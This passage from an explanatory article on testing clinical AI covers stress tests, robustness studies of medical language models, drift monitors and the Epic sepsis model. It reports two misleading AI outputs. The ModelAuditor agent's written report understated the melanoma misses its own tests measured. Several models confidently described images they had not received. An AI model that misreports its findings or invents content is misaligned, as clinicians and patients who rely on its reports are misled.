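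Training a neural network also starts from randomly chosen values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using the same images and procedure and changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The ten networks had similar AUCs on the ordinary test of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the added variation (P = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

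The team did the same with a network that classifies skin conditions from photographs. Overall accuracy was similar across the ten copies, but accuracy on particular skin types varied more. The evidence here is weaker, because the spread was larger than chance would readily produce for only one skin type, a fairly dark one with 798 images (P = 0.03). The team checked four skin types, and the probability that at least one would reach that level by luck is about 11%. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

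A third experiment used 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The team moved each patient's record to a different time of day and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect staff routines, since nurses usually take routine samples in the morning and extra samples from patients who worry them. The versions had similar scores on ordinary tests, but their scores fell and spread apart after these changes, especially when the team made both together. Some versions therefore relied on staff routines more than others.

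With underspecification, a model that works on the new camera may score just as well on familiar data as one that doesn't, and which one the designers get is a matter of chance. The chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital had a different problem. That shortcut raised the test score, so training on those data favoured it. Because underspecified training can produce either kind of model, a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a company retrains its product, even with the same code and data, it needs to run the tests again.

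### Altering the images

To run a stress test on images, designers choose an alteration and several strengths of it. For brightness, they might use 70%, 85%, 100%, 115% and 130% of the original. They run the model on the same labelled images at each level, and the level where its sensitivity falls below what they can accept is an estimate of one operating bound. Designers can also add noise, blur the images or change the contrast to imitate different scanners and settings.

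Designers can test whether a system relies on markings by adding or removing them, as DeGrave's team did when it swapped the left-right markers between X-rays. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. Comparing the network's output for the same lesion with and without ink would show this reliance directly.

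Changing one condition at a time gives strong evidence about causes because everything else stays the same. But the method assumes that the change leaves the right answer unchanged, which can fail if, for example, an image is blurred so much that nobody could see a small tumour in it. A real change of scanner also alters contrast, noise, resolution and processing together, which adjusting brightness alone may not reproduce.

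Passing one test is also weak evidence that a system will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design to classify everyday photographs, then tested them on images damaged in several ways. The networks that were most accurate on one kind of damage were not reliably more accurate on another.

### An agent that chooses the tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet that chooses which alterations to test. A designer supplies a trained image model and some labelled images, then answers questions about where clinicians will use the model. Two copies of the language model debate which alterations and measures suit that setting. ModelAuditor then runs the tests, writes a report and suggests changes to the training. An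 audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

In one trial, Kuhn and Buettner told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use a well-known melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. In ModelAuditor's tests, modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, meaning it missed 41% of melanomas before the change and 53% after. The warning in ModelAuditor's written report was that under typical clinic lighting the classifier "would miss every third melanoma", so a designer who read only the prose would have underestimated the problem.

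Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on a separate collection of skin photographs with uneven lighting, off-centre lesions and visible hair. Its AUC fell by more than 15%, which they take as confirmation of the audit. The drop is consistent with the audit's findings, but it can't show that lighting was responsible, because these photographs differ from the training images in many ways at once.

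Their test of the suggested repairs is more convincing. They retrained four types of network on images altered as the agent recommended, to teach the networks to ignore those differences. For comparison, they trained the same networks on unaltered images and, separately, on images altered with AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations for any kind of image. The table shows results averaged over the four types, on images from a source not used in training.

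| Images from a new source | No alterations | Standard set | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node slides (balanced accuracy) | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

The agent's choices helped in all three cases, but for the slides and the X-rays, the standard set gave most of the same benefit. The agent made a clear difference for skin lesions, where the standard set did harm. The repairs didn't recover all of the loss. The retrained networks had a balanced accuracy of nearly 99% on slides from familiar hospitals, but about five points less on slides from the new one.

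ModelAuditor selects from a fixed list of 22 alterations to an image's pixels, such as rotation, blur and compression. None simulates older patients, a rarer disease or a different treatment, so this kind of audit could not have found anything like the asthma pattern. Programmers can add to the list, but only changes that someone has thought of and knows how to simulate. Which alterations the agent selects also depends on what the designer tells it about the clinics. Testing alterations one at a time misses combinations, which did the most damage in the kidney experiment, and 22 alterations form 231 pairs alone. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated shifts "can never be exhaustive" and recommend monitoring after deployment.

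### Language models with no single validated context

Unlike the chest X-ray networks, which had a narrow validated context, general-purpose language models such as GPT and Gemini have no single validated context, because people ask them about any disease, in any country and in their own words. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue that these models still need testing for each task and place. They cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and written cases, but these are easy to alter one feature at a time.

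In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered how patients describe themselves by having GPT-4o rewrite cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more anxious. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. With the original wording, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of decisions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

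A rewrite can change the medical facts by accident, for instance by making a pain sound worse. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
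| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence of their stability because the team had kept only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative. MedGemma was among the most stable models but had the lowest accuracy on the original wording, so stability alone is not a good reason to choose a model. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had earlier also found that changes in gender and style altered models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

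In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in 68 multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

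Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning. That may be right, but the change also makes the questions harder, because the model has to reject every specific option instead of recognising a good one. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. Patients also don't come with a list of options, so the test is better evidence about exam scores than about where a model would fail in a clinic.

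### Taking the image away

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested several language models that accept images, using medical quiz questions with the images removed. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them. The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the image because it usually declined to answer. This counts as failure on the benchmark, but in a clinic declining would be the right response.

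A good score without images shows that the test is flawed, because the wording of the questions must give answers away. It doesn't prove that the model ignores an image when it has one, and GPT-5 gained 29 points from the images on those 175 questions. Swapping the image tests more directly whether the model uses it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, although they caution that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

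*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar swap with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When the team substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right, four systems repeated their original answer on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. Another system answered yes whatever the image.

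For users, a missing image may be the more practical danger. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images they had not supplied. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images, on average more than 60% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent images, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis with no sign that the upload failed. Designers can find this problem in minutes, and ordinary software can check that a file has arrived.

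### Moving the patient to another country

A change of country is harder to interpret than a change of tone, because the right advice sometimes depends on the country. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same description, in six languages, of two weeks of headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. In 30 runs per language, the model recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese or Hindi runs, although it rated the symptoms about equally severe. When the English message placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 7%.

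Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's customs, which would suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo but not one in San Francisco. This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the rates would have become similar when every message said that the patient was in the United States, but they ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. The study also covers one set of symptoms and includes no clinicians for comparison, so it can't show which of these rates was right.

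Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, changed only the name of the country in records of people screened for kidney disease in Bangladesh. They started with 65 patients in whom two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had both detected the disease. When the records named other countries, Qwen3 detected it in as few as 50 of them. Because of how the patients were chosen, the number detected could fall but not rise. Still, the countries that produced similar results did not have similar rates of kidney disease or similar health systems, so the model was not sensibly adjusting for prevalence.

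*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and tests the newest models, seven versions of Google's Gemini up to 3.8 Flash. The researchers used *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with separate American and international editions, to write 731 pairs of cases for which the two editions recommend different care. On average, the models followed the recommendations in about 69% of the American cases and 58% of the international ones. When they supplied the right edition, the international figure rose to 77%. Supplying the wrong edition sharply reduced performance on both sets of cases.

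They tested concept shift in the same way, with 630 cases based on recommendations revised between December 2025 and September 2026. The models gave the current advice in 71% of cases and often gave the old advice instead. Providing the revised text raised the figure by 15 points, while providing the superseded text lowered it well below 71%. A hospital that gives a model its own protocols can therefore improve the advice, but an outdated file among them can make it worse.

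These figures come from cases chosen because the guidance differs, so they overstate how often ordinary advice would be wrong. The team works at Google, and Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the answers. But in a sample of 200 answers, the grades matched physicians' ratings exactly for 89%.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and the rewording and exam studies used models that are well out of date. Newer models do better in some respects. On Bergamaschi's main set of 3,200 cases, adherence rose from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes more often described images that were missing than older versions did. The evidence that country and date affect advice is fairly recent, but it is unclear whether the latest models still change their advice when a patient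 sounds anxious.

### Models that adapt to their context

Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues argue that models should respond to context more, as long as they do it well. According to TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics*, a report on their *Nature Medicine* paper, they describe "contextual errors", answers that sound reasonable but are wrong for the particular patient. A model trained mainly on one specialty's data may concentrate on a single organ and miss a disease that affects several. A model that gives the same recommendation in South Africa, the United States and Sweden is probably wrong in at least one of them. Zitnik and her colleagues propose training data and tests that include such context, and models that shift their focus between specialties, places and patients' circumstances as they run.

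Bergamaschi's results support the argument about place, because the right regional guidance improved the advice. The example about specialties is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested the same case in different specialties.

An adaptive model would be harder to validate. A tester can treat any change in the answer as an error if the model is meant to ignore the country, but needs to know the right answer for each country if the model is meant to adapt. There are also many contexts to test, since ten specialties, 20 countries and three types of clinic make 600 combinations. A test of 60 patients with no failures rules out a failure rate above about 5%. Testing every combination to that standard would take 36,000 patients, and some results would become outdated whenever a guideline changed. Designers could test fewer combinations if they assumed that similar ones give similar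 results, but the experiments with language and country names are a reason to check that assumption first.

A model that adapts to context can also fail in a new way, by getting the context wrong. In Wong's experiment, the model's stated reasons never mentioned geography, so a user could not have seen that it had guessed a country. Wong suggests that a system should ask where the patient is before giving advice. The user could then correct a wrong location, but the designers would still have to test whether the advice for the correct location was good.

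## Tests of software that warns when a model is outside its limits

Stress tests before deployment cover only the changes that someone thought to simulate. Designers can also add software that runs alongside a model and warns when an input looks unfamiliar, a prediction looks unreliable or the patients seem to have changed. If these warnings worked well, users could rely on a model without knowing its limits in advance.

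### How a system can produce a warning

An out-of-distribution detector scores one input at a time. A common method, the Mahalanobis score, uses the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes an image. Designers work out the average of each number over the training images, and its standard deviation, which measures how much it normally varies. For a single number x, the score of a new image is

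|x − average| / standard deviation

Suppose two of these numbers average 50, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other has a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 55 scores 0.5 on the first and 5 on the second. The full formula combines all the numbers and allows for correlations between them. The designers then run the detector on familiar images that they kept out of training, and often set the threshold so that 95% of these pass, which makes the false-alarm rate 5%.

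Abstention usually relies on the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and if the highest one is below a chosen minimum, the system gives no answer and a clinician takes the case. In an invented example, a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, or 10%. It abstains on its 200 least confident predictions, which include 70 of the errors. That leaves 30 errors among the other 800 patients, or 3.75%, and gives clinicians 200 extra cases to assess. Abstaining lowers the error rate only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If errors were equally common at every confidence level, abstaining on 200 patients would remove 20 errors and leave the error rate at 10%.

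A drift monitor compares a batch of recent patients with an earlier batch. It first reduces each patient's data to a short list of numbers, which can simply be the model's predictions. It then calculates how far apart the two batches are. One measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

similarity within the old batch + similarity within the new batch − 2 × similarity between the batches

where each term is an average over pairs of patients. If the patients haven't changed, two patients from different batches are about as alike as two from the same batch, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be chance, the software shuffles patients between the batches many times and recalculates. It reports a shift if, say, fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one.

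None of these warnings requires a confirmed diagnosis for the new patients, so the software can issue them before anyone knows whether the predictions were right.

### Detectors on medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of microscope slides, surgical video and scans. They trained a model in each field and sorted the other datasets by how much they differed from its training data. One model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using one type of brain MRI. For this model, the most similar datasets came from a different scanner or type of MRI. Next came brains with strokes or tumours, and CT scans, while the least similar datasets showed hearts and abdomens. Rankings of detectors on everyday photographs did not carry over to these images, so a company that picks the winner of a general benchmark may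 get a poor detector for medical use.

A model for brain scans will rarely receive a heart scan, but it will eventually receive a brain scan showing a disease missing from its training data. Gutbrod and colleagues describe an earlier contest, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, that included both unseen conditions and artificially damaged scans. The detectors' performance varied so much between kinds of anomaly that none was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

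In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs free of ink, rulers and colour charts. They then measured how well detectors picked out photographs that contained ink or a chart. Across seven benchmarks, some industrial, they tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings. Most methods did worse when the foreign object's colour differed from that of the region the network had learned to examine. On skin images, the Mahalanobis score's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. The team also recoloured the charts digitally to rule out other differences between the photographs.

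Black ink was not easier to detect, even though it looks less like skin. Anthony and colleagues explain this using the formula above. Colour varies a lot among ordinary images, so the internal numbers that respond to it have large standard deviations, and the score gives less weight to their unusual values. When the team removed the colour-sensitive part of the calculation, the effect shrank for several methods.

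Ink and charts are foreign objects, though, and an unfamiliar skin disease may differ from familiar ones only in its texture or border. These results therefore don't show how often a detector would catch a new disease. In the international skin-lesion contest, the algorithms had particular difficulty with diagnoses that weren't in their training data, so a reliable warning would be valuable in those cases.

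Some changes are easier to detect because the hospital already records them. A new scanner, for example, usually appears in the technical data stored with each image. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a monitor called CheXstray that combines these data with the model's predictions and a summary of each image. But nobody records that a photograph contains ink, so a monitor can detect it only from the image.

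### False alarms in a busy department

Suppose a radiology department takes 500 X-rays a day and 5 of them are truly unusual. Its detector catches 80% of unusual images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. These rates are assumptions, and they give the following daily totals:

| | Truly unusual | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 25 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 470 |

The department receives about 29 alarms a day, and one in seven is correct. If only one X-ray in 1,000 is unusual, the department gets about 25 alarms a day, but only about one in 60 is correct. Checking them at two minutes each would take staff most of an hour a day. The designers could raise the threshold until only 0.5% of ordinary images trigger an alarm, which would mean two or three false alarms a day, but the detector would miss more of the unusual images.

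Even when an alarm correctly flags an unusual image, the model may have read that image accurately. If the model reads half of the unusual images correctly, only about 2 of the 29 alarms point to an error on an unusual image. If it also misreads 4% of the ordinary X-rays, it makes about 20 more errors a day, and a detector that looks only for unfamiliar images would miss nearly all of them.

Drift monitors raise fewer alarms because they test whole batches, but one that tests every day at the 5% level will still raise about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed, or about 4 at the 1% level. If each day's batch overlaps with the previous day's, the false alarms will tend to come in runs, which could look like a real shift.

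### Confident answers to unfamiliar questions

Abstention does not replace a separate detector, because models can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Position*, a critique of popular detection methods, argues that nobody should expect low confidence on such inputs from a classifier trained only on known categories. For example, a program for telling cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. Anthony and colleagues cite an experiment comparing images with and without real artefacts, which found that the artefacts can produce predictions as confident as those for familiar images. Abstention is therefore better suited to borderline cases, such as a lesion with both benign and malignant features, than to inputs unlike anything in the training data.

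A language model can also state in words how sure it is, but its tone is a poor guide. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested in 2026 confidently described images they had not been given. Repeating a question gives a partial check on stated confidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and found that it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

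If each question has one right answer, at most one of two different answers can be right, so GPT-4's average accuracy over the two attempts can't have been above about 87%. If it had stated 95% confidence in every answer, that confidence would have been too high on average. Its accuracy could have been lower than 87%, because a model can also give the same wrong answer twice. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the retest did not measure its stated confidence directly. Still, the change in answers suggests that a confidence threshold chosen for one version of a model may be wrong a few months later, because companies update these models and their answers can vary at random.

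### Shifts made up of ordinary images

A change in the mix of patients can reduce a model's accuracy even though no single patient is unusual. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They first trained a model without any fives, and a detector based on the model's confidence caught 80% of the fives they showed it, with a 5% false-alarm rate. When they trained a model on all ten digits and gave it a batch of only fives, the detector flagged 4% of them, no better than chance, because the training data had contained thousands of fives and each one looked normal.

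Digits are much simpler than medical images, but the same problem arises when a hospital takes a model validated on adults of all ages and uses it mostly for elderly patients. Each patient resembles someone in the training data, but if the model is less accurate for older people, its overall accuracy falls.

A monitor that compares batches can detect some of these shifts. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested such monitors using 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. They created new batches with a different mix of patients or image quality. Their best method trained a second network to tell the old images from the new ones. If that network does better than guessing on images it has not seen, the two batches differ. The table shows how often the method detected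 each shift after training on 1,000 images.

| What differed in the new batch | 30 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other illnesses present | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Image quality | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Sex | 7% | 8% | 4% |

False alarms stayed close to the rate the team had set, and the detection rate for shifts in patients' sex was about as low as false alarms alone would produce. With 30,000 training images, that detection rate rose to 79%, but many clinics would take years to collect that many images.

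Missing that shift would have done little harm here, because the model found 66% of the patients who needed referral (its sensitivity) among both men and women, and its specificity was 98% for both. Sensitivity varied more by ethnicity, from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients, though only 261 test images came from Native American patients and not all of them showed the disease. A shift towards Latin American patients, who were already the majority, was harder to detect than a shift towards a smaller group. The best method needed about 2,000 training images to detect it almost every time, and two other methods failed.

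Sample size was also a problem for chest X-rays. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replaced part of a batch with X-rays of men only. With 4,000 images, their monitor reported a shift when the replaced part reached 40% of the batch. With 500 images, it reported none, even at 50%. The monitor was also much more sensitive to some groups than to others. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. They point out that a small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and clinicians could be relying on a faulty model in the meantime.

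### Ten years of patients at seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested monitoring and repair together. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and ran it on later data as if it were in use.

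The monitor needed no outcomes from the new patients. It collected the model's predictions for two groups of patients and compared them using the maximum mean discrepancy. The team chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the records. They then tried it on real differences between groups and periods:

| Difference | Did the monitor report a shift? |
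|---|---|
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly at younger ages |
| Men or women only | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care centres | Yes |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
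| First pandemic wave, April 2020 | Yes |

Doctors use BNP to look for heart failure, D-dimer for blood clots and troponin for heart damage. The number of BNP and D-dimer tests changed in 2015 and 2018, although the paper is inconsistent about which test changed when.

The team then used the recorded deaths to check whether these shifts had reduced the model's accuracy. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The BNP change also lowered the AUC for patients with nervous system diseases by 0.26. Moving the model from community to academic hospitals reduced the AUC by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over, but gave mixed results among younger patients. A hospital with only the monitor's single P value would have known something had changed, but not that patients with respiratory disease were among those most affected.

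Subasri and colleagues retrained the model on recent patients whenever the monitor reported a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and the reported gain in AUC over leaving the model unchanged through the pandemic was 0.44. That figure is hard to believe. In the team's earlier tests, the model's AUC for the main disease groups was between 0.75 and 0.87. Even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have been at 0.43, worse than guessing, yet the monitor found no shift for the pandemic as a whole. The team also appears to have chosen the retraining settings on the same 18 months it used to measure the gain. Updating plausibly helped, but this figure isn't a reliable guide to how much.

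Retraining could also make the model worse. When the team trained it for too long on new data, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier patients. Adding more data from community hospitals consistently hurt its performance at academic ones. The study was a simulation on old records, so it couldn't test what happens when doctors act on the predictions and so change the outcomes used for the next update.

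It is unclear whether the monitor should have flagged the troponin upgrade. A more sensitive test can change what a positive result implies about a patient's risk, but Subasri and colleagues don't report whether the model became less accurate. The monitor could not detect a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged, such as a new treatment that saved patients without altering their recorded data.

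### Changed data and wrong predictions

Data can change without making a model less accurate on the usual measures. Kore and colleagues also ran their monitor on real X-rays from before and during the pandemic, part of a collection of 239,235 from a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, but the model's average AUC for the 14 findings it was trained to recognise barely changed. COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the stable AUC does not show that the model was safe for patients who had it.

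Performance on individual findings can also decline without much change in the average. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more.

A model can get worse on one measure and better on another. In Koch and colleagues' retinal data, the model was 94% accurate at identifying who needed referral among patients without other illnesses and 90% accurate among patients with them. But its sensitivity was higher for patients with other illnesses, at 82% compared with 58%. If a clinic began to see more of these patients, the model's overall accuracy would fall, but it would miss a smaller share of the people who needed referral.

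The opposite case, in which a model is wrong but its inputs look normal, is more dangerous because an input monitor raises no alarm. Huang and colleagues' example of vaccination, which lowers the risk of death associated with a given X-ray, could be such a case. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured case. Their software recorded every prediction by BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, BEACON's predicted risk fell, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A day-old result can be an ordinary value, so a detector that checks only values could miss the problem. Noori and colleagues found it by linking predictions to what later happened to the patients.

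Designers can measure the two kinds of change separately. The *dashi* software by Fernández-Narro and colleagues has one part that scores the difference between batches of data from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and another that tests how well a model trained on one batch predicts outcomes in the others. The second part trains its own simple models and does not test the one the hospital uses. A drop in their performance gives the hospital a good reason to check its own model, but does not measure that model's accuracy.

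A drift alarm is most useful as a signal to collect new diagnoses. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women, which was once its patient mix. If women now make up 90% of patients, the model's real accuracy is 81%, but the check still gives 89%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a hospital can use a monitor to decide when to change its sample. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, likewise recommends combining monitors that need no diagnoses with regular retesting on new patients, and checking subgroups as well as averages.

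### Tests on shifts that researchers chose

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which shifts to test, which tends to make detectors look better than they would in a hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues, for example, split each unusual dataset in two, adjusted the detectors' settings on one part and scored them on the other. The detectors were therefore scored on new images with a kind of shift they had already been adjusted for. A hospital can't adjust its detector to a change that hasn't happened yet, and the right settings differ from one change to another. Anthony and colleagues cite a finding that the network layer that works best with the Mahalanobis score for one kind of artefact can be the worst for another.

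Researchers also tend to test with large, clean shifts. Koch and colleagues often filled the new batch entirely with one subgroup, whereas a hospital's patients usually change gradually. Their monitors detected a shift in image quality less often when it was weaker. Their best method also had to be trained on images from the new setting. One hundred images were enough when their quality was lower than any in the original data, but some subtler shifts took hundreds or thousands.

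Tests also often contain an unrealistic proportion of unusual images. Anthony and colleagues' chest X-ray test had 1,282 altered images and 1,282 ordinary ones. With that mix, 94% of alarms from a detector that catches 80% of unusual images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones would be correct, compared with 14% in the radiology department above.

The score also depends on what researchers count as unusual. In some benchmarks, a detector should accept a change in image style because the right diagnosis is the same. Gutbrod and colleagues think a medical detector should flag it, because a model trained on few images may not handle the change well. Flagging a low-contrast X-ray would therefore count as a false alarm on the first kind of benchmark and a correct warning on theirs.

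Researchers can't entirely avoid choosing which shifts to test, because they can calculate a detection rate only if they know which inputs are unusual. The pandemic is a useful exception, since researchers didn't design the shift but know when it happened. Radiologists could easily see that a rare pattern of lung damage had become common and that fewer patients were coming in with other diseases. But the chest X-ray monitor reported the change late, and the Toronto monitor reported it only for April 2020.

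## Systems observed in everyday clinical use

The pandemic also affected models that nurses and doctors were already using, and people noticed a growing number of alerts on the wards. Observing a system in use can show how staff respond to its output and whether they notice when it fails, which tests on stored records can't.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

When the University of Michigan published *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic Systems' electronic record software. In 2018 Epic released a model that warns of sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Many hospitals set it to alert staff at a score of 5 or 6. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported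 an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, their figures give these totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
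| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases the model caught. An alert might have helped in the other 183, or one in every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. In Jercich's report *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company calls the Michigan set-up "hypothetical" because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. It also says that the researchers chose a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 cases. The point about the 183 cases is fair, but the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The model missed 67% of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher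 one. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came too late to be useful.

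Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 Michigan stays:

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Early scores are based on less information, so some drop in performance was likely, but 0.47 is no better than guessing.

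The main problem was that hospitals wanted the model to warn staff before they suspected sepsis, and Epic's figures did not measure how well it did that. The model did not simply work at one hospital and fail at another, because its AUC at Michigan was higher than Epic had reported when its predictions were counted generously.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an isolated one.

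The Michigan results appeared about three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed it. Researchers at a customer's hospital found the problem. A nurse could hardly have noticed it from individual patients, because a missed case produces no alert and a false alert looks much like a reasonable precaution.

### The alerts that Michigan switched off

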